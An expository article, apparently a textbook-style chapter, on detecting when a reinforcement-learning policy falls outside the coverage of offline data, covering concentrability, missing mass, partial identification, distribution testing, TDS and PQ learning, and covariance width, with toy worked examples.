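# Detecting When a Policy Falls Outside the Coverage of Offline Data

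## What coverage means and why a safety check depends on it

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, where each decision changes the situation in which the next is made. In offline reinforcement learning, the only data are past records, and new decisions cannot be tried out in the environment. Coverage is the extent to which those records contain information about the situations a particular decision rule would lead to. A rule that acts much like the one that produced the records stays within the situations they cover, but one that acts differently may soon reach situations for which there is no evidence, so any forecast of what happens there is not based on data.

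The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the environment is in a state $s$ (the position of a vehicle, the condition of a patient), an agent takes an action $a$, and the environment moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$. These probabilities are the environment's dynamics, and they depend only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in every state. An offline dataset is a list of $n$ transitions $(s,a,s')$, and the behaviour policy is the policy that chose the actions in it. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) treats the transitions as independent draws from one fixed distribution. In real logs, each transition begins where the last one ended, but the theory often extends to them.

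Suppose a verifier receives such a dataset and a policy that has never run in the environment, the queried policy. The verifier must decide whether a claim about this policy holds, such as that it earns at least a certain reward or spends at most a certain share of its time in a dangerous state. A natural way to do this is to fit a world model, an estimate $\hat P$ of the dynamics, to the dataset and run the policy in the model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, describe how a prediction error can make an unsafe action look acceptable. In their example, a robot is near a hidden obstacle. The model loses track of the obstacle and predicts a clear path, the planner selects that path, and the robot has too little time to stop. They add that when people use a model to evaluate policies, the value of the evidence depends on whether the simulated conditions cover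 the domain in which the system will operate.

### Occupancy, density ratio and concentrability

The occupancy of a policy is how often it visits each state-action pair when it runs in the real environment. With a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, which gives a visit $t$ steps ahead the weight $\gamma^t$, the formula is

$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr_\pi(s_t=s,\ a_t=a).$$

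The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the values of $d^\pi(s,a)$ over all pairs add up to one. Without discounting, if every run instead stops after each step with probability $1-\gamma$, then $d^\pi(s,a)$ is the share of all steps that the policy spends at that pair. The density ratio is $d^\pi(s,a)/d^D(s,a)$, where $d^D(s,a)$ is the frequency of the same pair in the distribution that generated the data. The concentrability coefficient $C_\pi$ is the largest density ratio over all pairs, where $0/0$ counts as 0 and a positive number over 0 counts as infinity.

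For example, suppose a machine is either cool or hot, and can run slow or fast. Every episode starts with the machine cool. Running slow always leaves it cool at the next step, and running fast always leaves it hot. After each step, the episode ends with probability one half. The log comes from an operator who mostly ran the machine slow and never ran it fast when it was hot. Policy A runs the machine fast when it is cool and slow when it is hot. Policy B always runs it fast.

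| State, action | Frequency in data | Occupancy of A | Ratio for A | Occupancy of B | Ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cool, slow | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cool, fast | 0.20 | 0.67 | 3.3 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| hot, slow | 0.10 | 0.33 | 3.3 | 0 | 0 |
| hot, fast | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | infinite |
| **Concentrability** | | | **3.3** | | **infinite** |

Policy A differs a good deal from the operator, and yet the log contains everything it does. Policy B spends half its steps at a pair that the log cannot contain, however long it gets. The coefficient reacts only to the worst pair: if policy A ran fast in one hot step out of a hundred, it would visit the missing pair about once in 300 steps, and its coefficient would be infinite too. (The missing mass, a later topic, measures how much of the behaviour is affected.)

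Suppose a verifier tests policy B on a model fitted by counting transitions. The model's dynamics are exact for the three pairs in the log, but the log has no records of a hot machine running fast. In such a case, the counting method in Chen and colleagues gives every next state the same probability, purely to keep the model a valid set of probabilities. Under policy B, the machine is then hot in 40 per cent of steps in the model, but 50 per cent in reality. A claim that it is hot at most 45 per cent of the time would therefore pass in the model even though it is false of the real machine. A million more records from the same operator would change neither figure. If $p$ is the probability that a hot machine stays hot when it runs fast, the true share is $1/(3-p)$, which can be anything from 33 to 50 per cent, and the model's 40 per cent comes from setting $p = 1/2$ by convention.

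Coverage is better measured over single state-action pairs than over whole runs, because the ratio for a whole run can grow exponentially with its length. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, Jiang and Xie (2025) give the example of an environment with one state and two actions, where the behaviour policy picks each action half the time. A policy that always takes the same action has a density ratio of 2, but over a run of 20 steps it is $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as likely as the behaviour policy to produce its sequence of actions. A modest dataset is still enough to evaluate this policy. The dynamics depend only on the current pair, so records from different runs can be combined to estimate the outcome of a run that never took place.

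### Three things that "out of distribution" can mean

People use "out of distribution" for at least three different situations, and the toy machine shows each of them.

In one of them, a state-action pair is missing from the data, just as the log has no record of the hot machine running fast. Whether a pair is missing depends only on the pair and the dataset, not on the policy.

In another sense, coverage fails when a policy often reaches state-action pairs that are missing from the dataset. Policy B often reaches the missing pair, while policy A does not. Whether a policy reaches it depends on the dynamics as well as the dataset, because the policy must enter the hot state before it can take an unusual action there.

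In the remaining case, the environment changes after the records end. Suppose the machine's fan wears out, so that a hot machine now stays hot even when it runs slow. Every pair on policy A's path is in the log and the model fits the log perfectly, but the model predicts that the machine is hot in a third of policy A's steps when it is now hot in half of them. Comparing the policy with the old dataset cannot reveal this change. Detecting it requires a new observation in which the next state differs from the one the model predicted.

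The field's terminology does not separate gaps in coverage from changes in transition dynamics. *A Unified Algorithmic Framework for Hybrid Reinforcement Learning in Tabular MDPs* (2026) studies shifted transition dynamics, but its review of earlier work uses "distributional shift" to mean the gap between the behaviour policy and the policies under evaluation. Coverage concerns which state-action pairs are missing from the data and which policies reach them, so a dataset can cover a policy completely even if the environment has changed since the data was collected.

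### Features, linear MDPs and low-rank MDPs

In a two-state machine every pair recurs. A camera image or a full medical record almost never does, so nearly every pair that a policy reaches has a count of zero, and counting no longer separates the familiar from the strange. A feature map $\phi$ deals with this by turning each pair into a vector of $d$ numbers, through which data from one pair can bear on another. How far they do so depends on what one assumes about the environment. In a linear MDP,

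$$P(s'\mid s,a) = \langle \phi(s,a), \mu(s')\rangle, \qquad \phi \text{ known},$$

where $\mu(s')$ is a vector of $d$ unknown numbers for each next state and the brackets mean that one multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up. If the vector of a new pair lies exactly halfway between the vectors of two pairs in the data, then its next-state probabilities also lie halfway between theirs. The verifier can predict what happens at a pair that nobody ever visited. In a low-rank MDP the structure is the same, but the features are unknown too:

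$$P(s'\mid s,a) = \langle \phi^\star(s,a), \psi^\star(s')\rangle, \qquad \phi^\star \text{ to be learned}.$$

Plain counting is the special case in which each pair has its own coordinate ($d=4$ for the machine), so data on one pair give no information about the others. With fewer coordinates, coverage depends on whether the data span the directions in feature space that the policy uses. Jiang and Xie point out that the data can span these directions even when the concentrability coefficient is infinite. Covariance width and the relative condition number measure this kind of coverage.

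The linear bounds require a strong assumption, that the environment is a linear MDP. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, places this among the strictest of the usual conditions on how well features represent an environment. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, warns that applying the bounds to arbitrary features from a deep network breaks the assumption and may lead to misplaced confidence. In a low-rank MDP, the same records must be used both to learn the features and to show that the features cover the policy.

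### The coverage number inside a guarantee

Theorems about offline learning do give error bounds, and it is worth seeing where coverage enters them. Suppose the true dynamics are among a finite set $\mathcal P$ of candidate models, and the verifier picks the candidate that makes the observed next states most probable. Jiang and Xie give the standard result: with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d^D}\big[\|\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a)-P(\cdot\mid s,a)\|_1^2\big] \lesssim \frac{\log(|\mathcal P|/\delta)}{n},$$

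where $\lesssim$ hides a constant factor. The left side is an average over the data distribution. It puts no limit at all on the error at a pair whose frequency in the data is zero.

The verifier needs the error where the policy goes. Let $J(\pi)$ be the policy's expected discounted reward, $\hat J(\pi)$ the same quantity in the fitted model, and $V_{\max}$ the largest total reward possible. The gap between $J$ and $\hat J$ is at most $\gamma V_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ times the average model error over the policy's own occupancy. To get from that average to the average over the data, one uses the fact that a non-negative quantity has at most $C_\pi$ times as large a mean under $d^\pi$ as under $d^D$. Together these steps give

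$$|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)| \lesssim \frac{\gamma V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C_\pi\,\log(|\mathcal P|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The same bound applies to safety. If the "reward" is 1 at each step spent in a dangerous state and 0 otherwise, $J(\pi)$ is the expected discounted time in danger.

The verifier knows or chooses every quantity on the right except $C_\pi$. If $C_\pi$ is a hundred times larger, the error bound is ten times wider, and restoring the original bound takes a hundred times as many records. Steier gives the example of a problem with only five features and a coefficient of 10,000, and calls the resulting bound vacuous despite the simple structure.

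### Why a learner can do without the number and a verifier cannot

Most of this theory is about learning a good policy, which now requires much weaker coverage than it once did. Earlier results assumed all-policy coverage, meaning that one finite bound on $C_\pi$ holds for every policy. The toy log fails this condition only because of policy B. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, define an environment's coverability as the smallest such bound that any data distribution could achieve. In some environments, even that bound is too large to be useful. Jiang and Xie mention a branching tree in which each path is a separate policy. With two actions and 20 steps, every data distribution leaves some policy with a coefficient of at least a million. Single-policy coverage requires only that the data cover one policy, usually the best one or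 a good one. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes recent work as generally moving from all-policy to single-policy coverage.

Pessimism, the principle of preferring policies whose estimated value is well supported by the data, made the weaker condition sufficient. Chen and colleagues show why it is needed with an example of two slot-machine arms. The good arm pays 1 on average and has all but one of the records. The bad arm pays 0 on average and has the one remaining record. Each payment includes random noise with variance 1. A learner who takes the arm with the higher recorded average loses at least 0.075 in expectation, however many records there are, because one lucky draw can make the bad arm look better. A pessimistic learner instead subtracts from each average a penalty that shrinks as that arm's records accumulate,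 then takes the arm with the highest result.

A pessimistic learner runs the same way whatever the coverage coefficient is, but in Chen and colleagues' theorem for MDPs, the required sample size grows in proportion to the best policy's coefficient. If coverage is bad, the learner ends up with a mediocre policy. If the coefficient is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee a better policy than the behaviour policy, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

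A verifier cannot switch to a safer policy in this way, because it has to assess the policy it is given. Wang and colleagues note that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically, so a policy trained inside the same world model may well visit regions where the model overestimates its performance. The bound on model error holds for all policies simultaneously, and Jiang and Xie observe that searching through many policies therefore adds no extra term to a model-based guarantee. But $C_\pi$ in the final bound is the coefficient of whichever policy the search returns, and an ordinary search does nothing to keep that coefficient small.

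The theorems assume that $C_\pi$ is finite, and *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) still lists single-policy concentrability among its assumptions. Steier says that nobody can compute the coefficient exactly from data, because its definition refers to the unknown optimal policy. A verifier avoids this problem by having the queried policy, but still faces the one that Jiang and Xie describe. They call $C_\pi$ "generally inaccessible" because the occupancy depends on the dynamics. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) defines the coefficient through the model's errors instead of through visits. This version is never larger than the density-ratio version, since a policy may leave the data in places where the model happens to be right, but identifying those places also requires the true dynamics. With the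 toy machine, a verifier who wants to know how often policy B runs the machine fast while it is hot can only simulate the policy in the fitted model. The simulation gives 40 per cent, the same figure that the convention for missing pairs produced in the first place.

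## What data alone can and cannot reveal about coverage

The coverage tests a verifier can run depend on what it has. In the data-only case, the verifier has the fixed dataset and can look up the queried policy's choice of action in any state. With deployment states, the verifier also has a sample of states that the queried policy reached in the real environment, but no record of what came next. Work on classifiers calls such inputs unlabelled, because the quantity to predict is missing. With deployment transitions, the verifier has the next states too, so it can compute observed residuals, the gaps between the model's predictions and what happened.

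Before anyone runs the policy, only offline data is available for judging its coverage. States collected under a different policy cannot replace deployment states, because they show where that other policy goes.

### The first exit from the data

Using the density ratio seems circular when the verifier has only the data. The verifier would already need to know what happens outside the data to find out how often the policy goes there.

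But the verifier can work out one part of the policy's behaviour, namely everything up to its first uncovered action. Let $K$ be the covered region, the set of state-action pairs with positive frequency in the data distribution, and let $\rho(s_0)$ be the probability that a run starts in $s_0$. Consider a run that passes through covered pairs only and then, at step $t$, takes its first pair outside $K$. The probability of this path is

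$$\rho(s_0)\,\pi(a_0\mid s_0)\,P(s_1\mid s_0,a_0)\,\pi(a_1\mid s_1)\cdots P(s_t\mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1})\,\pi(a_t\mid s_t).$$

Each factor $P$ is conditional on a covered pair, so enough data determine it. The factors $\pi$ come from the policy itself. The starting probabilities come from the data, provided that logged runs start in the same way as the policy's runs will. (If runs can end early, the chance of continuing enters as one more known factor.) Adding up all such paths gives the missing mass,

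$$m_\pi=\sum_{t\ge 0}\Pr_\pi\big[(s_0,a_0),\dots,(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})\in K,\ (s_t,a_t)\notin K\big],$$

which is the share of the policy's runs that leave the covered region at least once. The dynamics outside $K$ appear nowhere in the formula.

Policy B starts with a cool machine and runs it fast, so the machine is hot at the next step if the episode continues. Half of all episodes end before that step. In the other half, the policy runs the hot machine fast, so its missing mass is one half. If policy A ran the machine fast in one hot step out of a hundred, its missing mass would be about 0.7 per cent, even though its concentrability coefficient would be infinite.

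Yin and Wang (2021), in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, build the same idea into an artificial environment with an absorbing state, which a run can never leave. Every state-action pair without records leads to this state with zero reward. The probability of being in the absorbing state at a given step is the sum of the first-exit probabilities at all earlier steps. Every transition in the artificial environment is either covered or fixed by construction, so once the covered transitions are known, simulation gives the missing mass. Estimating it from a limited number of records is a separate problem, discussed in a later section.

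### Two environments that produce the same data

Suppose the queried policy visits a state $s$ at most once per run, with probability 0.5, and takes action $b$ there with probability 0.3. The data never contain $b$ in $s$, but they cover everything else the policy does. The policy's missing mass is then $0.5\times 0.3=0.15$.

Now take two environments that differ only in what $b$ does in $s$. In one, $b$ is harmless, and in the other, it always leads to failure. If the covered paths contribute a failure probability of 0.02, the policy fails in 2 per cent of runs in the harmless environment and in 17 per cent in the dangerous one. The claim that it fails in at most 10 per cent of runs is therefore true only in the harmless environment.

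No test can use the data to tell the two environments apart, because the behaviour policy never takes $b$ in $s$ and each possible dataset therefore has the same probability in both. A test that uses only the dataset and the policy must accept the claim equally often in both environments. If it accepts the claim at most 5 per cent of the time where the claim is false, it also accepts it at most 5 per cent of the time in the harmless environment, where the claim is true. Reporting an estimate instead of a verdict doesn't help much, because the midpoint, 9.5 per cent, is off by 7.5 percentage points in both environments, and any other estimate is further off in one of them.

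The data place the policy's failure rate between 2 and 17 per cent, an interval whose width is the missing mass. This can be enough to settle a claim about the policy. A claim that it fails in at most 20 per cent of runs is true in every environment consistent with the data, and a claim of at most 1 per cent is false in all of them. So whether a missing mass of 0.15 matters depends on where the claimed limit lies relative to the interval.

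For rewards in general, Yin and Wang prove a corresponding inequality. Let a run have $H$ steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each, let $v^\pi$ be the policy's expected total reward, and let $v^{\dagger\pi}$ be the same quantity in the environment with the absorbing state. Then

$$v^\pi-\sum_{h=2}^{H+1} d_h^{\dagger\pi}(s_h^\dagger)\ \le\ v^{\dagger\pi}\ \le\ v^\pi,$$

where $d_h^{\dagger\pi}(s_h^\dagger)$ is the probability of being in the absorbing state at step $h$. Early exits count for more, because a run that leaves the data at step 3 of 20 leaves the rewards of 18 steps unknown. More episodes from the same behaviour policy do not shrink this gap. Yin and Wang give the example of a clumsy doctor who only ever uses one treatment.

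An earlier analysis, *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020), also uses an absorbing state, but it counts escapes to pairs with insufficient data as well as pairs with none. This is closer to what a verifier needs in practice, since a single record gives little information about a random transition. Its bound is loose, though. Yin and Wang point out that its gap grows with the square of the effective horizon, so it can exceed the largest possible loss.

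Even the tighter interval can be wider than necessary, because a run may return to the covered region, where the data determine the dynamics again. If each step is weighted by the chance that the episode lasts that long, the machine under policy B is cool for the first half of the steps and hot for the next quarter, and the last quarter comes after the run leaves the covered region. Treating that last quarter as unknown puts the share of hot steps between 25 and 50 per cent. The true range starts at 33 per cent, because the policy heats the machine again whenever it cools down.

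Statisticians call this situation partial identification, meaning that even unlimited data would only narrow a quantity down to an interval. In medical studies, the counterpart of coverage is overlap, the condition that every kind of patient has some chance of receiving each treatment. *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* (2025) proves that overlap cannot simply be dropped. Suppose patients of some kind never receive the treatment when it would lead to either of two particular outcomes. Without assumptions about the distributions, there are then studies in which the average effect cannot be recovered.

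A narrower interval requires an assumption about the region without data. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) compares two. The first is that outcomes lie between known limits, as in the example with action $b$. The second is smoothness, which means that outcomes change by at most $L$ per unit of distance between inputs, so a nearby covered point limits the possible outcomes at an uncovered one. Smoothness can give a shorter interval, but estimating its endpoints takes far more data. With $n$ records and $d$ features, the squared error falls in proportion to $n^{-1}$ under known limits and to $n^{-2/(d+2)}$ under smoothness. With ten features, halving the squared error takes twice as many records under known limits and 64 times as many under smoothness. The verifier also has to supply $L$, and the data cannot confirm that it holds where there are no data.

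### Why counting fails in large state spaces

So far we have assumed that the verifier knows which pairs belong to $K$. In practice it has only a sample from the data distribution, and a pair may be missing from the sample because it is impossible or because it is rare. A long log is enough to tell these cases apart for the toy machine, but usually not in a large state space.

Forty yes-or-no attributes are enough to give about $10^{12}$ states. Suppose the data consist of $n=100{,}000$ independent draws and all $N=10^{12}$ states are equally likely. The expected number of repeats, counted as pairs of draws that land on the same state, is

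$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2N}\approx 0.005.$$

If the data distribution instead covers only a random half of the states, the expected number of repeats is 0.01. Either way, the verifier will almost certainly see 100,000 different states. Such a list looks the same in both cases, so the best possible test beats a coin toss by less than one percentage point. A policy that lands on a random state is always covered if the distribution covers every state, but falls outside coverage half the time if it covers only half.

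Collecting states during deployment does not solve this. With another 100,000 states drawn from the policy's own distribution, the expected number of matches between the two samples is 0.01 if the distributions are identical and zero if they share no states, so counting matches cannot distinguish full coverage from none.

Computer scientists have determined how many samples such comparisons need when nothing is known about how the states relate to each other. They usually measure the distance $\varepsilon$ between two distributions by summing the absolute differences in probability over all $N$ states, so it is at most 2. *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (2010) reports that distinguishing a uniform distribution from one at distance $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $\sqrt N/\varepsilon^2$ samples, while naively learning the whole distribution takes a number proportional to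 $N$. *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (2013) shows that comparing two unknown distributions takes on the order of $\max\{N^{2/3}/\varepsilon^{4/3},\,N^{1/2}/\varepsilon^2\}$ samples. These tests only have to distinguish equal distributions from distant ones. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (2021) covers the harder task of distinguishing distributions within $\varepsilon_1$ of each other from those at least $\varepsilon_2$ apart, and proves a lower bound that grows as $N/\log N$ when both distances are fixed.

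| Task | Growth with $N$ | For $N=10^{12}$, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| Tell uniform from far from uniform | $N^{1/2}$ | $10^6$ |
| Tell equal from far apart | $N^{2/3}$ | $10^8$ |
| Tell close from far apart | $N/\log N$ | $4\times 10^{10}$ |
| Learn the distribution naively | $N$ | $10^{12}$ |

A queried policy is hardly ever identical to the behaviour policy, so equal-or-far tests are poorly suited to checking coverage. Close-or-far tests need very many samples, and a policy can be well covered without being close to the data. In the toy example, policy A's occupancy is at distance 1.4 from the data, out of a maximum of 2, yet no density ratio exceeds 3.3. A small distance does guarantee good coverage, because at distance $\varepsilon$ at most $\varepsilon/2$ of the policy's occupancy can lie outside $K$, but a large distance does not establish whether coverage is good or poor.

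Every practical test therefore has to assume some structure that makes records of one state informative about others. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) shows which predictions a classifier can guarantee under such an assumption. Its learner starts from a set of candidate classifiers that includes the true one, and certifies its prediction at a point only if all candidates that fit the training data agree there. If two of them disagree, either could be the true one, so no learner can guarantee an answer. The argument about action $b$ was the same, but here the region where a guarantee is possible depends on the candidates. The learner can certify only the points it has seen if every function is a candidate, but if the candidates are linear separators, it can certify points far away, even when the training and test distributions have no point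 in common.

The same definition works for world models. A state-action pair is covered, relative to a set of candidate environments, if all the candidates that fit the data give the same next-state probabilities there. With no restriction on the candidates, checking coverage reduces to counting how often the pair appears in the data. In a linear MDP, the covered pairs include any whose feature vector is a linear combination of feature vectors in the data. Coverage guarantees a correct prediction only if the true environment is among the candidates. Otherwise, the candidates that fit the data can all give the same wrong prediction, and their agreement won't reveal the error.

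### Verifiable and unverifiable learning

Wagenmaker and Pacchiano (2022), in *Leveraging Offline Data in Online Reinforcement Learning*, show why a verifier cannot rely on the theorems about pessimistic learners, even though those theorems need data on only one good policy. They call an algorithm verifiable if, for every environment in the class under study, the policy it returns when it stops is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value with probability at least $1-\delta$. An unverifiable algorithm only has to reach a point after which its policies are that good, and it need not be able to detect when it has reached that point.

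Choosing a near-optimal slot-machine arm can take less data than verifying that it is near-optimal. If all the arms pay within $\varepsilon$ of each other, any choice is near-optimal without a single sample, but nobody could know this without trying them. In Wagenmaker and Pacchiano's main example, arm 1 of $A$ arms pays 1 on average and each of the others pays $1-3\varepsilon$. The dataset contains many pulls of arm 1 and none of the others. A pessimistic learner correctly picks arm 1, the only arm with evidence in its favour, but the same data could have come from a setting in which arm 2 pays more. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano prove that any verifiable algorithm must collect on the order of $\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ further samples from each of the other arms. For $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.05$, that is about 1,200 pulls per arm, up to a constant factor.

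They also give a condition under which offline data alone are enough, for linear MDPs. Let $\phi_{\pi,h}$ be the average feature vector of policy $\pi$ at step $h$, and let $\Lambda_h$ be the sum of $\phi\phi^\top$ over the recorded pairs at that step. With $V^\star$ the best possible value and $V^\pi$ the value of $\pi$, the main requirement is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \frac{\phi_{\pi,h}^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi_{\pi,h}}{\max\{(V^\star-V^\pi)^2,\ \varepsilon^2\}}\ \le\ \frac1\beta\qquad\text{for every step } h,$$

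where $\beta$ grows with the number of features, the length of a run and the required confidence. The maximum runs over a set of policies that is certain to include a near-optimal one. For slot machines, the numerator is one divided by the number of pulls of an arm, so the condition asks for at least $\beta/\max\{\text{gap}^2,\varepsilon^2\}$ pulls of each arm, where the gap is how much less it pays than the best. Every arm needs some data, but a very bad arm needs much less than a nearly optimal one. The theorem also requires the data to cover every direction in feature space to some minimum degree. Wagenmaker and Pacchiano believe this second requirement is an artefact of their proof. The main one is necessary in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors and factors of the run length.

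The coverage a verifier needs depends on the claim. A claim that a policy is near-optimal compares it with all its rivals, so the data must cover the rivals too. A claim such as "this policy fails in at most 10 per cent of runs" concerns one policy, so the data only need to cover that policy. In the slot-machine example, the dataset is more than enough to show that arm 1 pays about 1, but it can't show that arm 1 is the best. If a safety case includes the claim that no available alternative is safer, the data must cover the alternatives as well.

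### Certifying or rejecting with unlabelled test inputs

Once the verifier has deployment states, a more recent line of theory becomes relevant. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, study a learner that receives labelled training examples and unlabelled test inputs, and may refuse to answer. They call this TDS learning. The learner either rejects, or accepts and outputs a classifier $\hat f$. If $f$ is the true labelling function, $\mathcal D$ the training distribution of inputs and $\mathcal D'$ the test distribution, then two conditions must hold, each with probability at least $1-\delta$:

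- **Soundness:** if the learner accepts, then $\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal D'}[\hat f(x)\ne f(x)]\le\varepsilon$.
- **Completeness:** if $\mathcal D'=\mathcal D$, the learner accepts.

Soundness has to hold for every test distribution. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan note that fully comparing $\mathcal D$ with $\mathcal D'$ would take a number of samples exponential in the number of features $d$, even in simple cases. Their main method compares only the low-degree moments, which are averages of products of a few features. If a moment of the test inputs differs too much from its training value, the learner rejects. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training labels and uses the polynomial's sign as the classifier.

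Matching moments works for functions that lie between two low-degree polynomials whose average squared gap is small on the training distribution. The squared gap is itself a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments and stays small on a test distribution with matching moments. Because the function lies between the two polynomials everywhere, the fitted polynomial's accuracy carries over to the test distribution.

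Whether such learning is feasible depends on the class of functions and on $\mathcal D$. It takes time $d^{O(\log(1/\varepsilon))}$ for halfspaces (classifiers that divide the space by a flat boundary) with Gaussian training inputs, and $d^{O(\log(s/\varepsilon))}$ for decision trees with $s$ nodes and uniformly random yes-or-no features. But TDS learning can be much harder than ordinary learning. For convex sets, ordinary learning takes time of roughly $2^{\sqrt d}$, while every TDS learner needs $2^{\Omega(d)}$.

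Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, extended the framework from yes-or-no labels to numerical ones, and with that to neural networks. Their soundness condition limits the root-mean-square error on the test distribution to

$$\underbrace{\min_{f}\mathcal L_{\mathcal D}(f)}_{\text{opt}}+\underbrace{\min_{f}\big[\mathcal L_{\mathcal D}(f)+\mathcal L_{\mathcal D'}(f)\big]}_{\lambda}+\varepsilon,$$

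where $\mathcal L$ is the root-mean-square error and $f$ ranges over the class of networks. Opt is the best achievable training error, and $\lambda$ is the best total error of a single network on both distributions. The learner builds a feature map from both samples and checks whether the features' covariance matrices are nearly the same on training and test inputs. For networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, the running time is polynomial in all parameters, provided the training inputs are bounded and extreme values do not dominate their polynomial averages. The cost rises steeply with depth. The theorem assumes nothing about the test inputs, but it does need a limit on how large the test labels get, and Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues prove that some such limit is unavoidable.

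A verifier with deployment states can compute a certificate on the policy's real states and actions. This limits the average error over the policy's occupancy directly, without the concentrability coefficient, which is close to what the error bound for world models requires. However, a world model predicts a distribution over next states, whereas these theorems deal with a single label or number. Randomness in the environment also counts as error. If a robot's next position varies by 10 centimetres around its mean, then opt is at least 10 and $\lambda$ at least 20, so the certified error cannot be below 30 centimetres even without distribution shift.

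The term $\lambda$ is a more serious problem. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) uses a different training objective to remove the separate opt term from the guarantee, but $\lambda$ remains, and Stavropoulos notes that in general nobody can estimate it without test labels. For the toy machine with the worn fan, no single function predicts the next state well both before and after the change, so $\lambda$ is large. The guarantee is still formally true, but it is too weak to be useful, and a verifier without next states cannot tell this from the certificate.

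Completeness is also a weak guarantee for coverage testing. It requires the learner to accept when the two distributions are equal but lets it reject in every other case, so a learner that rejected every policy except the behaviour policy would satisfy it. Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, consider a tolerant version, in which the learner must also accept distributions that are close. Their main subject is PQ learning, where the learner rejects individual inputs. It outputs a classifier and a selector, which may reject at most a share $\eta$ of the training distribution. The classifier must make few errors on the test inputs that the selector accepts. Their algorithm builds the selector by repeatedly finding and removing a region that has much higher probability under the test distribution than under the training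 distribution.

Rejecting single inputs is much better suited to checking coverage. If the policy's density ratio is at most $C$ everywhere, a selector that rejects a share $\eta$ of the data can reject at most $C\eta$ of the policy's occupancy. With $\eta$ at 1 per cent, the selector would reject at most 3.3 per cent of policy A's steps in the toy example, even though policy A is far from the data.

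Without assumptions on the training distribution, the choice between rejecting whole test sets and rejecting single inputs makes no difference to what is computationally feasible. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, show how to turn any efficient TDS learner, which rejects whole test sets, into an efficient PQ learner, which rejects single inputs. A TDS learner that rejects has distinguished the test sample from the training sample, and many weak distinctions like this can be combined into a strong one that works on single inputs. It follows that, even for halfspaces, both tasks are at least as hard as a long-standing open problem about learning logical formulas. Efficient algorithms therefore need assumptions on the training distribution, unless the learner can request labels for inputs it chooses.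 Such requests make halfspaces tractable, but a verifier with a fixed dataset can't make them.

The data-only case does not meet the requirements of these theorems. The training inputs are logged states and actions, which need not look Gaussian or meet the other conditions, and consecutive records in a log are not independent draws. Most importantly, there are no test inputs. A verifier could generate some by running the policy in the fitted model, but they would follow the right distribution only until the run first leaves coverage. In the toy example, policy B's simulated runs visit only cool and hot states, both common in the log, so a test of states alone would find nothing unusual. To be valid, each simulated run would have to stop at its first uncovered state-action pair, and finding that pair already requires a test of coverage.

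## Scoring coverage with known features

A verifier that stops a simulated run at the first uncovered state-action pair needs a coverage score for each pair. In a linear MDP with a known feature map, a short calculation gives this score. The score is small when many records have feature vectors in the same direction as the queried pair's, and it comes with a bound on the model's error at that pair.

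### Covariance width

Let $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n$ be the feature vectors of the recorded pairs. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, combine them into the matrix

$$\Lambda=\sum_{i=1}^n \phi_i\phi_i^\top+\lambda I,$$

where the regulariser $\lambda>0$ makes $\Lambda$ invertible even if the data miss some directions entirely. The covariance width of a query $(s,a)$ is

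$$\|\phi(s,a)\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}=\sqrt{\phi(s,a)^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi(s,a)}.$$

Jin and colleagues use a separate matrix for each time step because the dynamics in their setting may change between steps. If each pair has its own coordinate, a pair with $N$ records has width $1/\sqrt{N+\lambda}$, so the width extends the square-root rule for averages to pairs that share features.

Suppose 100 records have features $(1,0)$, four have $(0,1)$, and $\lambda=1$. Then $\Lambda$ has 101 and 5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

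| Features of the query | Squared width | Width |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ | $1/101$ | 0.0995 |
| $(0,1)$ | $1/5$ | 0.447 |
| $(0.6,0.8)$ | $0.36/101+0.64/5$ | 0.363 |
| $(0.5,0.5)$ | $0.25/101+0.25/5$ | 0.229 |

No record has the features in the last two rows, yet both queries get a smaller width than $(0,1)$, which has four records. They lean partly on the well-recorded first direction. (In a linear MDP that contains $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the entries of every feature vector must add up to 1, because next-state probabilities do. So $(0.5,0.5)$ could occur there and $(0.6,0.8)$ could not, but the formula gives both of them a width.)

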